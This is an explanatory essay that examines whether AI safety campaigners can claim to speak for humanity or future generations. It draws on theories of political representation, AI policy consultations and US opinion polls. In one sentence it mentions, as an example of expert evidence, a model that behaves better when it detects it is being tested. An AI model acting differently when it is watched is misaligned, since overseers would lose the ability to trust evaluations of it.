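# AI safety advocates' claims to speak for humanity and future generations

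## What advocates claim, and what it means to speak for others

AI safety advocates are organisations and campaigners whose main concern is what they usually call existential risk, the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second could happen if people survived but lost for good the power to decide their own future. Advocates publish research, gather signatures, pay for advertising and give their views to governments and international bodies that consult on AI. Other groups do the same, but most of them speak for an identifiable set of people, as a chip maker does for its shareholders and a trade union does for its members. AI safety advocates want to protect everybody, including people born centuries from now, but humanity has never collectively chosen a spokesperson.

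Some advocates still write as if they held that position. The boldest wording comes from the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which more than fifty organisations launched on 15 September 2026, as Project Liberty announced in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition's website opens with the words: "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known AI safety organisations, and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. The coalition wants a future in which AI is "safe, democratized, and fair". Its work includes coordinating state, federal and international policy efforts, designing campaigns, and bringing together countries other than the United States and China. Its members include AI Safety Asia, but also groups that are not AI safety advocates in the sense above,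 such as the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank.

Campaigners had been more modest in 2023. On 30 May that year the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't call for any particular law. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the best-known signatories were the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three companies that build the most advanced systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Philosophers, pandemic scientists and a former president of Estonia also signed.

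On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines the term as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement's website lists 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

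*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the longest of all, with 33 principles. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a Future of Life Institute press release, faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures, progressive campaigners and AI researchers issued it on 4 March 2026, after a series of workshops and a meeting in New Orleans to ratify it. The principles cover off-switches for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, a bar on legal personhood for AI, criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and the conditional ban on superintelligence. The Declaration's website lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations as signatories, including Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

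### Three strengths of claim

These texts bring humanity into the argument in different ways, and only one of the ways is a claim to represent anybody.

An advocate can speak as a human being with a life at stake and perhaps children, which takes no permission or expertise. The list of endorsers on the Declaration's website, published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), includes examples. "Humanity" appears twice among the organisations. One individual endorser describes himself as a 12-year-old boy worried about our future as a species. He speaks for himself, and his message to a government is that he is worried.

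Most of what advocates publish argues about what is good for humanity. A doctor who writes that smoking harms people does not claim to represent smokers. Her claim is true or false regardless of who makes it, and readers can check it against evidence of lung damage and death rates. The same applies to the 2023 statement and to the Declaration's principle that "Humanity must remain in control", which is a view about how things ought to be. Famous names may make such claims more persuasive, because readers reasonably give weight to expertise, but the names are not part of what is claimed.

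Someone who speaks on humanity's behalf is making a representative claim, which means telling an audience that they speak or act for a group. Judging such a claim requires knowing who the speaker is. If a stranger tells a landlord "the tenants reject your offer", the landlord needs to know what connects the stranger to the tenants, and evidence about the offer won't tell him that.

Whether an advocate is right about the risks of AI is a separate question from whether the advocate can speak for others. Pointing out that nobody elected Geoffrey Hinton does not rebut the statement on extinction risk he signed in 2023. If the danger were as great as the most worried signatories believe, that would be an excellent reason to listen to them, but it would not make them representatives of people in Lagos or Jakarta who have never heard of them.

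By this standard, many advocates make no representative claim. The "we" in the superintelligence statement refers to the people who signed it. According to its introduction, the statement is meant to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, which is a fact about the signatories. The condition of public buy-in also suggests that they do not claim to speak for the public, since people who thought they already did would not need to wait for its agreement. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the text as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

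"Humanity has a Coalition" makes a different claim. Read literally, it means that the coalition acts for humanity as lobbyists act for the large AI companies. Further down the same page, the coalition states the more ordinary aim of delivering better outcomes for humankind. The slogan is weak evidence of a considered position, but it is also what a busy official is most likely to remember.

Advocates often shift between weaker and stronger claims within a sentence or two. In an appeal for supporters, the Future of Life Institute tells readers that anyone who is human is "already on the team" and then invites them to "represent #teamhuman". Being on the team requires only being human, but "represent" could mean either showing support, as a football fan does by wearing the team's colours, or speaking for the other eight billion members. The institute does not specify which it means.

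A clearer case comes from the launch of the superintelligence statement. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Aguirre as saying that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK. We did". The institute had asked Americans, in a national poll, so Aguirre was presenting an opinion held in one country as humanity's.

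Ekō's public petition for the Declaration, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), uses the language of elections. In it, the group writes of "we the people" and promises that enough signatures will give lawmakers "a political mandate". Winning candidates have a mandate because everyone entitled to vote had the chance to vote against them, but a petition gives opponents no way to register their disagreement. It can show that a great many people want something, which legislators have good reason to notice, but the signers speak only for themselves.

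### Which humanity?

Even a plainly representative claim leaves open whom the advocate speaks for. "Humanity" can refer to at least three constituencies (groups that a representative claims to speak for).

One group that advocates claim to speak for is everyone now alive. These people have opinions, and they disagree about AI as they do about most things. Asking them all would be expensive but conceivable.

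Advocates also invoke people who will live later. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a backer of the Declaration, spoke at its launch of a brighter future for "every generation to come", and the Pro-Human AI Coalition warns on its website that decisions now in the hands of a few corporations will have effects for generations. Neither remark is a claim to speak for the unborn, and none of the statements above contains one. The International Center for Future Generations comes closest, through its name, but in its mission text it offers analysis of where new technologies are heading and claims no mandate from anyone. *We have no science of safe AI*, a report for the centre by Janků, Reddel and colleagues, examines what it means for an AI model to be safe, a technical question whose answer does not depend on whether the centre speaks for future generations.

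Governments appeal to future people too. Participants in the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi referred in a declaration to the AI-enabled world that "future generations will inherit" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). An elected government gets its power over present affairs from voters, but future people have not voted for it or for any campaign group.

The third constituency is humanity as a whole that persists while its members change, as a university does. The Declaration refers to this whole in its principle against lock-in, under which AI development must not severely limit "humanity's future options". The definition of existential risk also depends on it, because "humanity's prospects" are not the prospects of any particular person. Philosophers dispute whether such a whole has interests of its own, beyond those of the people who make it up.

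What is good for one of these groups may not be good for the others. A ten-year delay in developing the most powerful AI, for example, might make a catastrophe less likely but also hold up some medical discoveries. A seventy-year-old with a failing heart might reasonably oppose the delay. People born in the next century would probably feel differently, if they could be asked, because they would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe and little from the delay. Humanity as a whole might also survive for a million years in conditions that nearly everyone living in them would hate. An advocate who says "humanity wants a delay" ignores these differences.

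### What it takes to represent someone

Most theories of political representation start from elected politicians, and most discussions still start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains Pitkin's simplest definition, that to represent people is to make them present again where they are absent.

Suppose the tenants of a block of flats elect one of their neighbours, Maria, to negotiate repairs with the landlord. Their vote is authorisation, the act by which a constituency gives someone the right to speak for it. A month later they meet, ask Maria what she said and why, and consider whether to replace her. Their power to do this is accountability, a constituency's power to demand reasons from its representative and to sanction or remove them. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge separates giving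 reasons from facing sanctions. Judges of the US Supreme Court, for example, publish reasons for their decisions although the public cannot vote them out. An advocacy group can also explain its decisions, even if the people it claims to speak for cannot remove it.

Authorisation also has limits, even when an organisation has signed a public statement. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* agree with "the spirit" of its principles, not necessarily with each one. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, attached its own statement, in which it puts work at the centre of the debate and refuses to concede that AI adoption is inevitable. Project Liberty Institute signed while noting that some provisions on liability and competition need more elaboration. These organisations gave the Declaration conditional support, while people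 who never saw it did not authorise it at all.

Suppose the meeting told Maria to ask for a new boiler, but she thinks the roof is in worse shape. If she asks for the boiler, she acts as a delegate, a representative who carries out the constituency's expressed wishes. If she argues for the roof because she believes it will serve the tenants better, she acts as a trustee, a representative who uses their own judgment to serve the constituency's interests. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them. Pitkin thought that a good representative must act in people's interest while staying responsive to what they want, and that a lasting conflict between the two is a sign of trouble. Advocates cannot be delegates for people not yet born, because those people have expressed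 no wishes.

Michael Saward, another theorist, holds that representation begins with a claim, before any meeting has taken place. If a tenant called Tom tells the landlord, without being asked to, that the tenants want a new boiler, the landlord is the audience for his claim. The landlord may treat Tom as the tenants' spokesman or send him away, and the tenants may back him or disown him. Saward also says that the claimant portrays the group in a particular way. Tom portrays the tenants as people who care about boilers. The Coalition's slogan portrays humanity as a single client facing a handful of corporations, but humanity's eight billion people include those corporations' employees, shareholders and satisfied customers.

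Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative just by treating them as one, for instance by inviting them to stand in for a group or by taking their word for what its members want. This can happen to people who never asked for the role, or who would refuse it if they knew. An official can therefore turn a careful scientist into "the voice of future generations" by printing those words on a name card. The scientist gains influence in the room, but Salkin is explicit that this is not authorisation by the people supposedly represented.

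Tom, who did ask for the role, is a self-appointed representative. The term comes from Laura Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* and covers anyone who claims to represent others without election or state authority. Her title repeats a question that *The Economist* asked in 2000 about the charities and protesters who said they were acting for the world's poor. The magazine thought the answer, nobody, was enough to dismiss them. Montanaro disagrees. Self-appointed representatives sometimes reach people whom elections leave out. Martin Luther King represented African Americans far beyond his own congregation, though no electorate had chosen him. The World Bank included Oxfam in talks on debt relief as a representative of the poor, who had few other ways to take part.

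Montanaro shares some of the magazine's unease, though, and she insists on the word "representative" because groups described that way take on obligations to the people they speak for, rather than answering mainly to their members and donors. On this view, an organisation that tells lawmakers "Humanity has a Coalition" owes humanity an explanation of what it is doing, regardless of who funds it.

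The African Americans King spoke for could also answer him, and many said they preferred Malcolm X. Tom's neighbours can tell him in person that he doesn't speak for them. Living people could in principle object to an advocate who claims to speak for humanity, although most will never learn of the claim, and people who will be born in 2150 have no way to object now.

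## How AI policy consultations decide who is heard

Organisations have three main ways to reach officials about AI policy. They can respond to a call for comments that is open to anyone, accept an invitation to a summit, forum or parliamentary hearing, or register for a process that admits only participants who meet the organisers' conditions.

### Open calls for comment

On 6 February 2025 the US government asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a statement of the Trump administration's priorities. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) allowed any interested person or organisation to send one response of up to 15 pages, which had to name its sender. The government did not ask respondents whom they represented. It promised to take comments "into consideration", but had already decided that the plan's purpose was to sustain and enhance America's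 "AI dominance".

NITRD, the federal office that ran the call for comments, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions. About 93% came from individuals, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Around 40% of those individuals gave no name or used an obvious pseudonym, despite the rule requiring names. Most wrote only a few lines, and about 95% of them wrote about AI and copyright.

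Roughly 8,800 of the 10,068 responses were about copyright, but the plan that the White House released that July does not mention it. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared the plan with the comments and found that it also left out federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, which many organisations had asked for. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the topics in the comments and the plan and concluded that the plan mostly reflects the concerns of the private sector. A comparison of topics can't show that companies persuaded the administration, which may have agreed with them from the start.

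AI safety advocates got a little of what they wanted. IFP counted 605 recommendations about gathering evidence of AI's risks, including calls to fund research into how AI models work internally. The plan backs that research and the testing of AI systems, though IAPP describes the plan's provisions on guardrails as slight nods. In its own comment, the Future of Life Institute urged the White House to protect the presidency from a loss of control over AI. This argument appealed to the White House's interests and did not depend on the institute speaking for anyone.

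The White House (2025) said the size of the response "reflects the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI". It treated the number of comments as a sign of public interest, not as a count of what people wanted.

When American agencies propose a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to invite "data, views, or arguments" from anyone and answer the significant ones, as *DOCKET* (2026), a study of AI-assisted comments on regulations, explains. An agency can answer a thousand copies of the same letter once, because they all contain the same argument. The AI Action Plan was not a regulation, so officials didn't have to answer the commenters' arguments at all.

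*DOCKET* also shows why agencies want many kinds of commenter. Companies wrote mainly about costs, law firms about the agency's legal authority to act, and trade unions about safety. No single group raised every concern, so an official who reads all the comments gets a more complete list of issues to consider, whether or not the unions' members agree with their unions.

Campaign groups and universities have an advantage when officials treat comments as a source of evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 potential AI regulations. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from governments, universities and civil society cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study did not measure whether regulators used the evidence.

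An open call for comments is a poor way to find out what a population thinks, because so few people answer. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three such calls in *Lost in Translation*. The US call, on AI models that anyone can download and modify, drew 326 comments, about one for every million Americans. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI. Colombia received 73 on its plans for adopting AI ethically, more than half of them from academics. Aaronson and Moreno found that officials in all three countries did little to publicise the calls and did not appear responsive to the comments.

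Canada's consultation on its AI strategy had more participants, over 11,300, and the government used language models to help sort their 64,600 answers. Its summary listed themes without saying how many people had raised each one. The minister's spokesperson did not comment when reporters asked how officials had weighted the answers, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. The news site did its own keyword count and found economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and harms in 34.6%. Counting keywords is crude, but readers can see how BetaKit got its figures.

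### Invited seats

Organisers of summits and forums choose whom to invite, so an organisation needs to be known to them and to seem worth hearing, but it doesn't need members or a vote.

AI safety advocates did well in invitation-only consultations in 2023. The British government invited the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Before the summit, the institute had published *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), which included a draft declaration for governments and a plan for what should follow. In Washington the same autumn, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. His guests at the forum on "doomsday scenarios" included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

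Invitations are scarce, so each is worth more than being one of 10,068 commenters. A host who wants one or two critics of the AI industry to attend has to choose which ones, and the organisations left out may never learn why.

### Registered participation

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. An open consultation on the code drew almost 430 submissions, according to EU Reporter's *Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice takes place*. Organisations and experts who wanted to take part in the drafting had to apply separately by 25 August 2024 to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, which checked whether they were eligible.

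The European Commission reported that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text and received 354 written submissions on the first draft. By the end, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 pieces of written or other feedback across three rounds of drafting.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) lists "AI safety experts" among the contributors, separately from academics and civil society organisations. One of the thirteen drafters was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The Commission appointed him for his expertise, and that role gave him far more say over the text than a participant could get by claiming to speak for humanity.

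Participants did not all have the same access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that the companies building the models, including 15 from the United States, had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting (reported in Euronews, 2025). They said other participants were mostly limited to upvoting questions and comments with emojis. But the European Commission says people at working-group meetings could speak, put questions to the chairs and answer polls. Both accounts may be accurate, since very few people can speak in an online meeting with hundreds of others.

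In June 2025, shortly before the code came out, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, of giving a few leading American companies privileged access at the last stage. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but said that it moved fast and took technical knowledge to follow. An AI safety organisation with researchers on its staff can keep up with such a process more easily than, say, a patients' association.

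The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Anyone could send a written submission beforehand, and 1,532 organisations and individuals did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The form asked for an organisation's name, stakeholder category and region. The OECD (2026) gave its category as "International Organisation" and its region as "Global". It works globally, but its 38 members are mostly rich countries, and it does not speak for other countries.

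Attending in person was harder, because the United Nations did not admit individuals without a formal affiliation. Campaign groups, universities and companies had to upload a signed nomination letter on official letterhead, and the organisers reviewed every request. The letter proved that a delegate spoke for an organisation, but not that the organisation spoke for anybody else.

More than 3,000 people took part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder entities. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. They think it is unclear how far the UN will act on the suggestions, and they regret the absence of the United States. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society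 Read Out Report* complains that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that participants had few chances to talk directly with governments.

The UN says that submissions "inform the agenda and deliberations". The Dialogue is not a negotiation, and it ended with a summary that the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote on their own responsibility. Nobody voted on the summary. A second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

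### Three grounds for giving a submission weight

None of these bodies published a formula for weighing one reply against another, but there are three common reasons for taking a submission seriously.

One reason to listen to a commenter is that AI affects them. A translator who has lost half her work to AI can describe what happened to her, and an official only has to believe her. Courts use a much stricter version of this idea when deciding who may bring a case. Colombia's officials took the idea seriously enough to ask commenters about their ethnicity, disability and sex, but the replies still came mainly from people with academic or technical backgrounds.

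People can also be heard because of what they know. An engineer who has discovered that a model behaves better when it detects a test has useful evidence to offer, even if the model will never affect her. Other engineers can repeat her experiment. Her employer and funding may be reasons to check the work more carefully, but they don't determine whether it is right.

The last is representation. If a union says that 50,000 translators want compensation, the official will want to know how many members it has, how it consulted them and whether they can replace its leaders. Without good answers, the official has little reason to think that translators want the scheme.

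If AI might kill everyone, then everyone is affected, including the officials who read the submissions and the chief executives who disagree with AI safety advocates. Being affected, the first ground for being heard, therefore gives these advocates only the same claim to a hearing as anyone else. To get extra weight, they have to have relevant knowledge or represent someone.

The Future of Life Institute once represented other people's views in a modest and fairly convincing way. Before the UN adopted its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy, the institute consulted 25 AI stakeholders, who proposed 93 principles in a first round. It used 253 votes and 33 reactions from a second round to condense these into five, and described its job as packaging the ideas while staying true to what participants had said. This is close to the work of a delegate, and it worked because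 the group was small and its members could answer questions.

The EU asks every organisation that joins its Transparency Register, a public database of lobbyists, whose interests it serves. European commissioners and their closest staff are supposed to meet only lobbyists who are on the register. Each organisation declares whether it promotes its own interests or those of its members, acts for clients, or represents no commercial interests. Groups that choose the last option have to publish their budget and name their largest donors. The declaration helps separate charities from trade associations, but it does not show whom a non-commercial group represents. A group that believes it speaks for humanity would choose the same option as a group that speaks only for its own staff.

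### One submission, ground by ground

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank formerly called the International Center for Future Generations, wrote to the UN before the Geneva meeting. CFG also works on climate intervention and neurotechnology, so it is only partly an AI safety advocate. But its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* invokes future people unusually directly and has passages that rest on each of the three grounds.

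Most of CFG's text relies on its knowledge of the subject. CFG argues that governments should measure what it calls the autonomy gap, the difference between how much independence the law allows an AI system and how much the system has in practice. It offers its Enforcement Tracker, a dataset of public enforcement actions under EU digital laws, as proof that this is possible. It also points out that a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, and that rules about how people use AI don't apply to those companies.

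An official who checked these claims carefully would find that CFG describes its tracker inconsistently. In three answers, CFG says that its tracker or its method covers the Digital Fairness Act, which was not yet law. In another, its list of the laws in the tracker leaves out that act and includes the Digital Markets Act and the data protection regulation GDPR. A list of fines and investigations also shows only what regulators have done, and inferring from it how independently an AI system behaves would take further work. These problems don't defeat the proposal, but they show how an official can test a submission based on knowledge without asking who CFG speaks for.

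When asked whose voices are missing, CFG names workers, pupils, patients and citizens who deal with automated public services, and says that they have no seat. It doesn't claim to be one of them or to know what they want. It asks the UN to hear testimony from teachers, doctors, social workers and trade unions. That would bring the UN closer to the people affected, but much of the testimony would still be second-hand, because teachers would be describing the experiences of pupils, and doctors usually those of patients.

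The same answer begins with future generations, who "cannot represent themselves because they do not yet exist". CFG wants each of the Dialogue's working groups to assess how its own proposals would affect later generations, and a permanent official, or rapporteur, to report on their interests. It cites the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales as a model. CFG adds that it "was created to put future generations into present-day technology decisions".

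This last sentence is the closest CFG comes to a representative claim. CFG doesn't say that future people authorised it, which would contradict its explanation that they don't exist. But the sentence suggests that CFG has a special connection with them, without giving the UN a way to check what that connection is. Deleting the sentence wouldn't weaken the case for an impact assessment, which depends on whether today's decisions about AI are hard to reverse and whether they will matter to people later. These are factual questions that anyone may raise.

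### When speaking for humanity makes a difference

A claim to represent humanity is nearly always rhetoric in an open call. The US government allowed one response per respondent, whether that was a trade association or a person complaining about stolen drawings. The superintelligence statement has about seven times as many signatures as the American call had responses, but it would have counted as one response if the Future of Life Institute had been able to submit it in March 2025.

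The Geneva Dialogue supports the same conclusion. The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN summarises as the benefits of AI for development, the divide between countries with and without AI capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. The summary does not mention future generations or human extinction. CFG's appeal may have influenced individual delegates, but it had no visible effect on the summary.

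When consultation seats are by invitation, the host has to decide who represents which interest. Suppose a minister has ten seats, has given six to companies and three to academics, and wants the last to go to "the public interest". An AI safety organisation that claims to speak for humanity may get it ahead of a consumer group with a million members and a narrower name. Because the claim can keep another group out, the minister ought to ask about it before sending the invitation. A minister who invites the same organisation because it understands how AI systems fail can ask about its research instead of whom it represents.

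A claim to speak for future people could matter even more when a body creates a new office for them, as CFG proposes. The UN would have to choose the rapporteur, write the job description and decide whom the rapporteur should consult. Organisations with "future generations" in their name or mission would be obvious candidates for all three tasks. The UN would be giving someone the power to speak for others, and a good record in AI research would not be enough to show who should have it.

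## Speaking for everyone now alive

Living people can contradict anyone who claims to speak for them, so pollsters can test the claim by asking them. Advocates seldom spell out the reasoning behind it, but it would go something like this:

1. Nearly everyone alive wants humanity to survive.
2. Advanced AI threatens humanity's survival.
3. A particular policy, such as a pause in building the most powerful systems, would reduce the threat.
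4. So the people who press for that policy speak for nearly everyone alive.

### From a shared interest to a policy

The claim that people want humanity to survive is hard to dispute, although surveys can make it look doubtful. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad reason. Hardly any of the 23% can have wanted extinction. They probably thought it too unlikely to count, or found the question confusing.

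But people can want to survive without wanting a pause in AI development. Similarly, a party that promises longer prison sentences does not speak for all burglary victims, even though nearly everyone wants less crime.

Suppose Ann thinks a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, while Ben thinks it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%. A pause has drawbacks, such as lost income and delayed medicines, and each of them would accept these only if it cut the risk by at least one percentage point. Ann expects a cut of five points, so she backs the pause, while Ben expects a tenth of a point and opposes it. Both want to survive and would accept the same drawbacks for the same gain in safety, but an advocate who told a minister that both wanted a pause would be wrong about Ben.

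Ben thinks that the danger is smaller than Ann does, and that a pause would remove a smaller share of it. If Ann persuaded him that a pause would halve the risk, he would expect to gain half a point and would still oppose it. If he persuaded her that a pause would remove only a tenth of the risk, she would expect to gain exactly one point and could go either way. Somebody else might accept all of Ann's figures and still oppose the pause because he would lose more from it. A man waiting for a drug that AI might help to discover could reasonably want a gain of ten points before supporting a pause.

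An advocate might reply that they speak for Ben's interests rather than his opinions. If Ann's figures are right, a pause would be good for Ben whether or not he knows it. This is a respectable argument for a pause, and it may change Ben's mind if the advocate puts it to him. But until it does, he and the advocate disagree about the facts, so it is odd for the advocate to claim to speak for him.

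People who want faster development can make the same kind of argument. They can say that nearly everyone wants a longer and healthier life, that advanced AI could cure the diseases that kill most of us, and that faster development would bring the cures sooner, and conclude that they speak for nearly everyone. If both sides came to the same consultation, officials would hear two groups claim to speak for humanity while asking for opposite things. Either side would have a stronger case with evidence that living people want the policy itself.

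### What Americans tell pollsters

Worry about extinction is now common in the United States. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from earlier that month. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain of it. "Moderate" could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another, so these answers don't show how many respondents are like Ann and how many like Ben.

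Concern seems to have grown, though by less than the 30-point gap between the Quinnipiac poll and an earlier YouGov poll. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the YouGov poll, from 2023, in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing humanity's extinction. Quinnipiac asked a different question, so the gap is not a reliable measure of change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better guide because it compares the firm's own results over time. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

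Most Americans also think that AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. In the survey, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly". An Economist/YouGov poll a few months earlier had put the overall figure at 71%, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

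Fewer people want AI development to stop than to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

The Politico poll shows the gap between fearing AI and wanting a pause. Landymore reports that 48% agreed with pausing development because AI is already advanced enough. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives more detail. Sputnik should not be relied on alone, but the figures that appear in both reports match. It reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 31% wanted to continue development. If these figures are right, at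 least 15% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk but did not back a pause. Some of them were undecided, and others may have thought, like Ben, that a pause would gain too little.

### How the wording changes the answer

Campaigners have found more support for a halt than independent pollsters have. In a February 2026 Future of Life Institute survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until certain conditions are met and 9% disagreed. The table compares this result with three others.

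| Poll | Sample | What people could support | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Banning superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | 69% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven, rated alongside other approaches | Just under two thirds |
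| Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | A pause because AI is already advanced enough | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% |

The policies are not identical, but much of the spread probably comes from the answer choices. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one option, and some who chose slowing down might have accepted a pause if there had been no milder option.

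The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey let people support as many approaches as they liked. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause, so many must have supported both. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular choice, so at least a few must have supported both. If people can back contradictory policies, their support is a poor guide to what they would choose.

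Conditions make a ban easier to accept. Rejecting the version that 69% supported means being willing to let companies build superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe or before the public is in favour. A permanent ban has less support, with 30% in the 2025 survey saying that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

The Future of Life Institute also asked the likely voters to choose between two visions of the future. One combined human control with limits on concentrated power, protection for children, strong privacy rights and legal liability for companies. In the other, AI would progress fast, with few heavy rules, and markets would decide what works. The vision with human control won by 80% to 10%, which the institute called a "clear mandate" for policymakers. But neither vision suited a voter who wanted both strict liability and fast progress, and a parent who chose human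 control out of worry about chatbots and children was counted as supporting every item in that vision.

Campaigners' polls don't always produce higher figures than independent ones. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while the institute's poll found 72% in favour of independent standards and rigorous oversight. Independent pollsters and campaigners agree that most Americans want stricter rules but disagree about whether most want a halt.

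The 86% also shows that people may still support a policy when a pollster names a drawback, but a different drawback can divide them. In a Politico poll, 43% said it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would accept more risk to keep the American lead, according to Sputnik.

### How much people care, and which people

Americans have several worries about AI, and extinction is not clearly the main one. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, said his biggest concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. Respondents could call every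 goal important, and all the goals concerned AI policy, so the results don't show how worry about AI compares with worry about rents or hospital bills.

A Quinnipiac University poll asked people to choose between two dangers, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The Future of Life Institute found that extinction barely stood out among the reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Extinction and the prospect of AI that nobody can control each scored 66%, and the concentration of power in the hands of the technology's creators scored 65%.

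Broad poll questions can hide these differences. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters think the Trump administration and Congress don't take AI's risks seriously enough, but respondents could have been thinking of unemployment as well as extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

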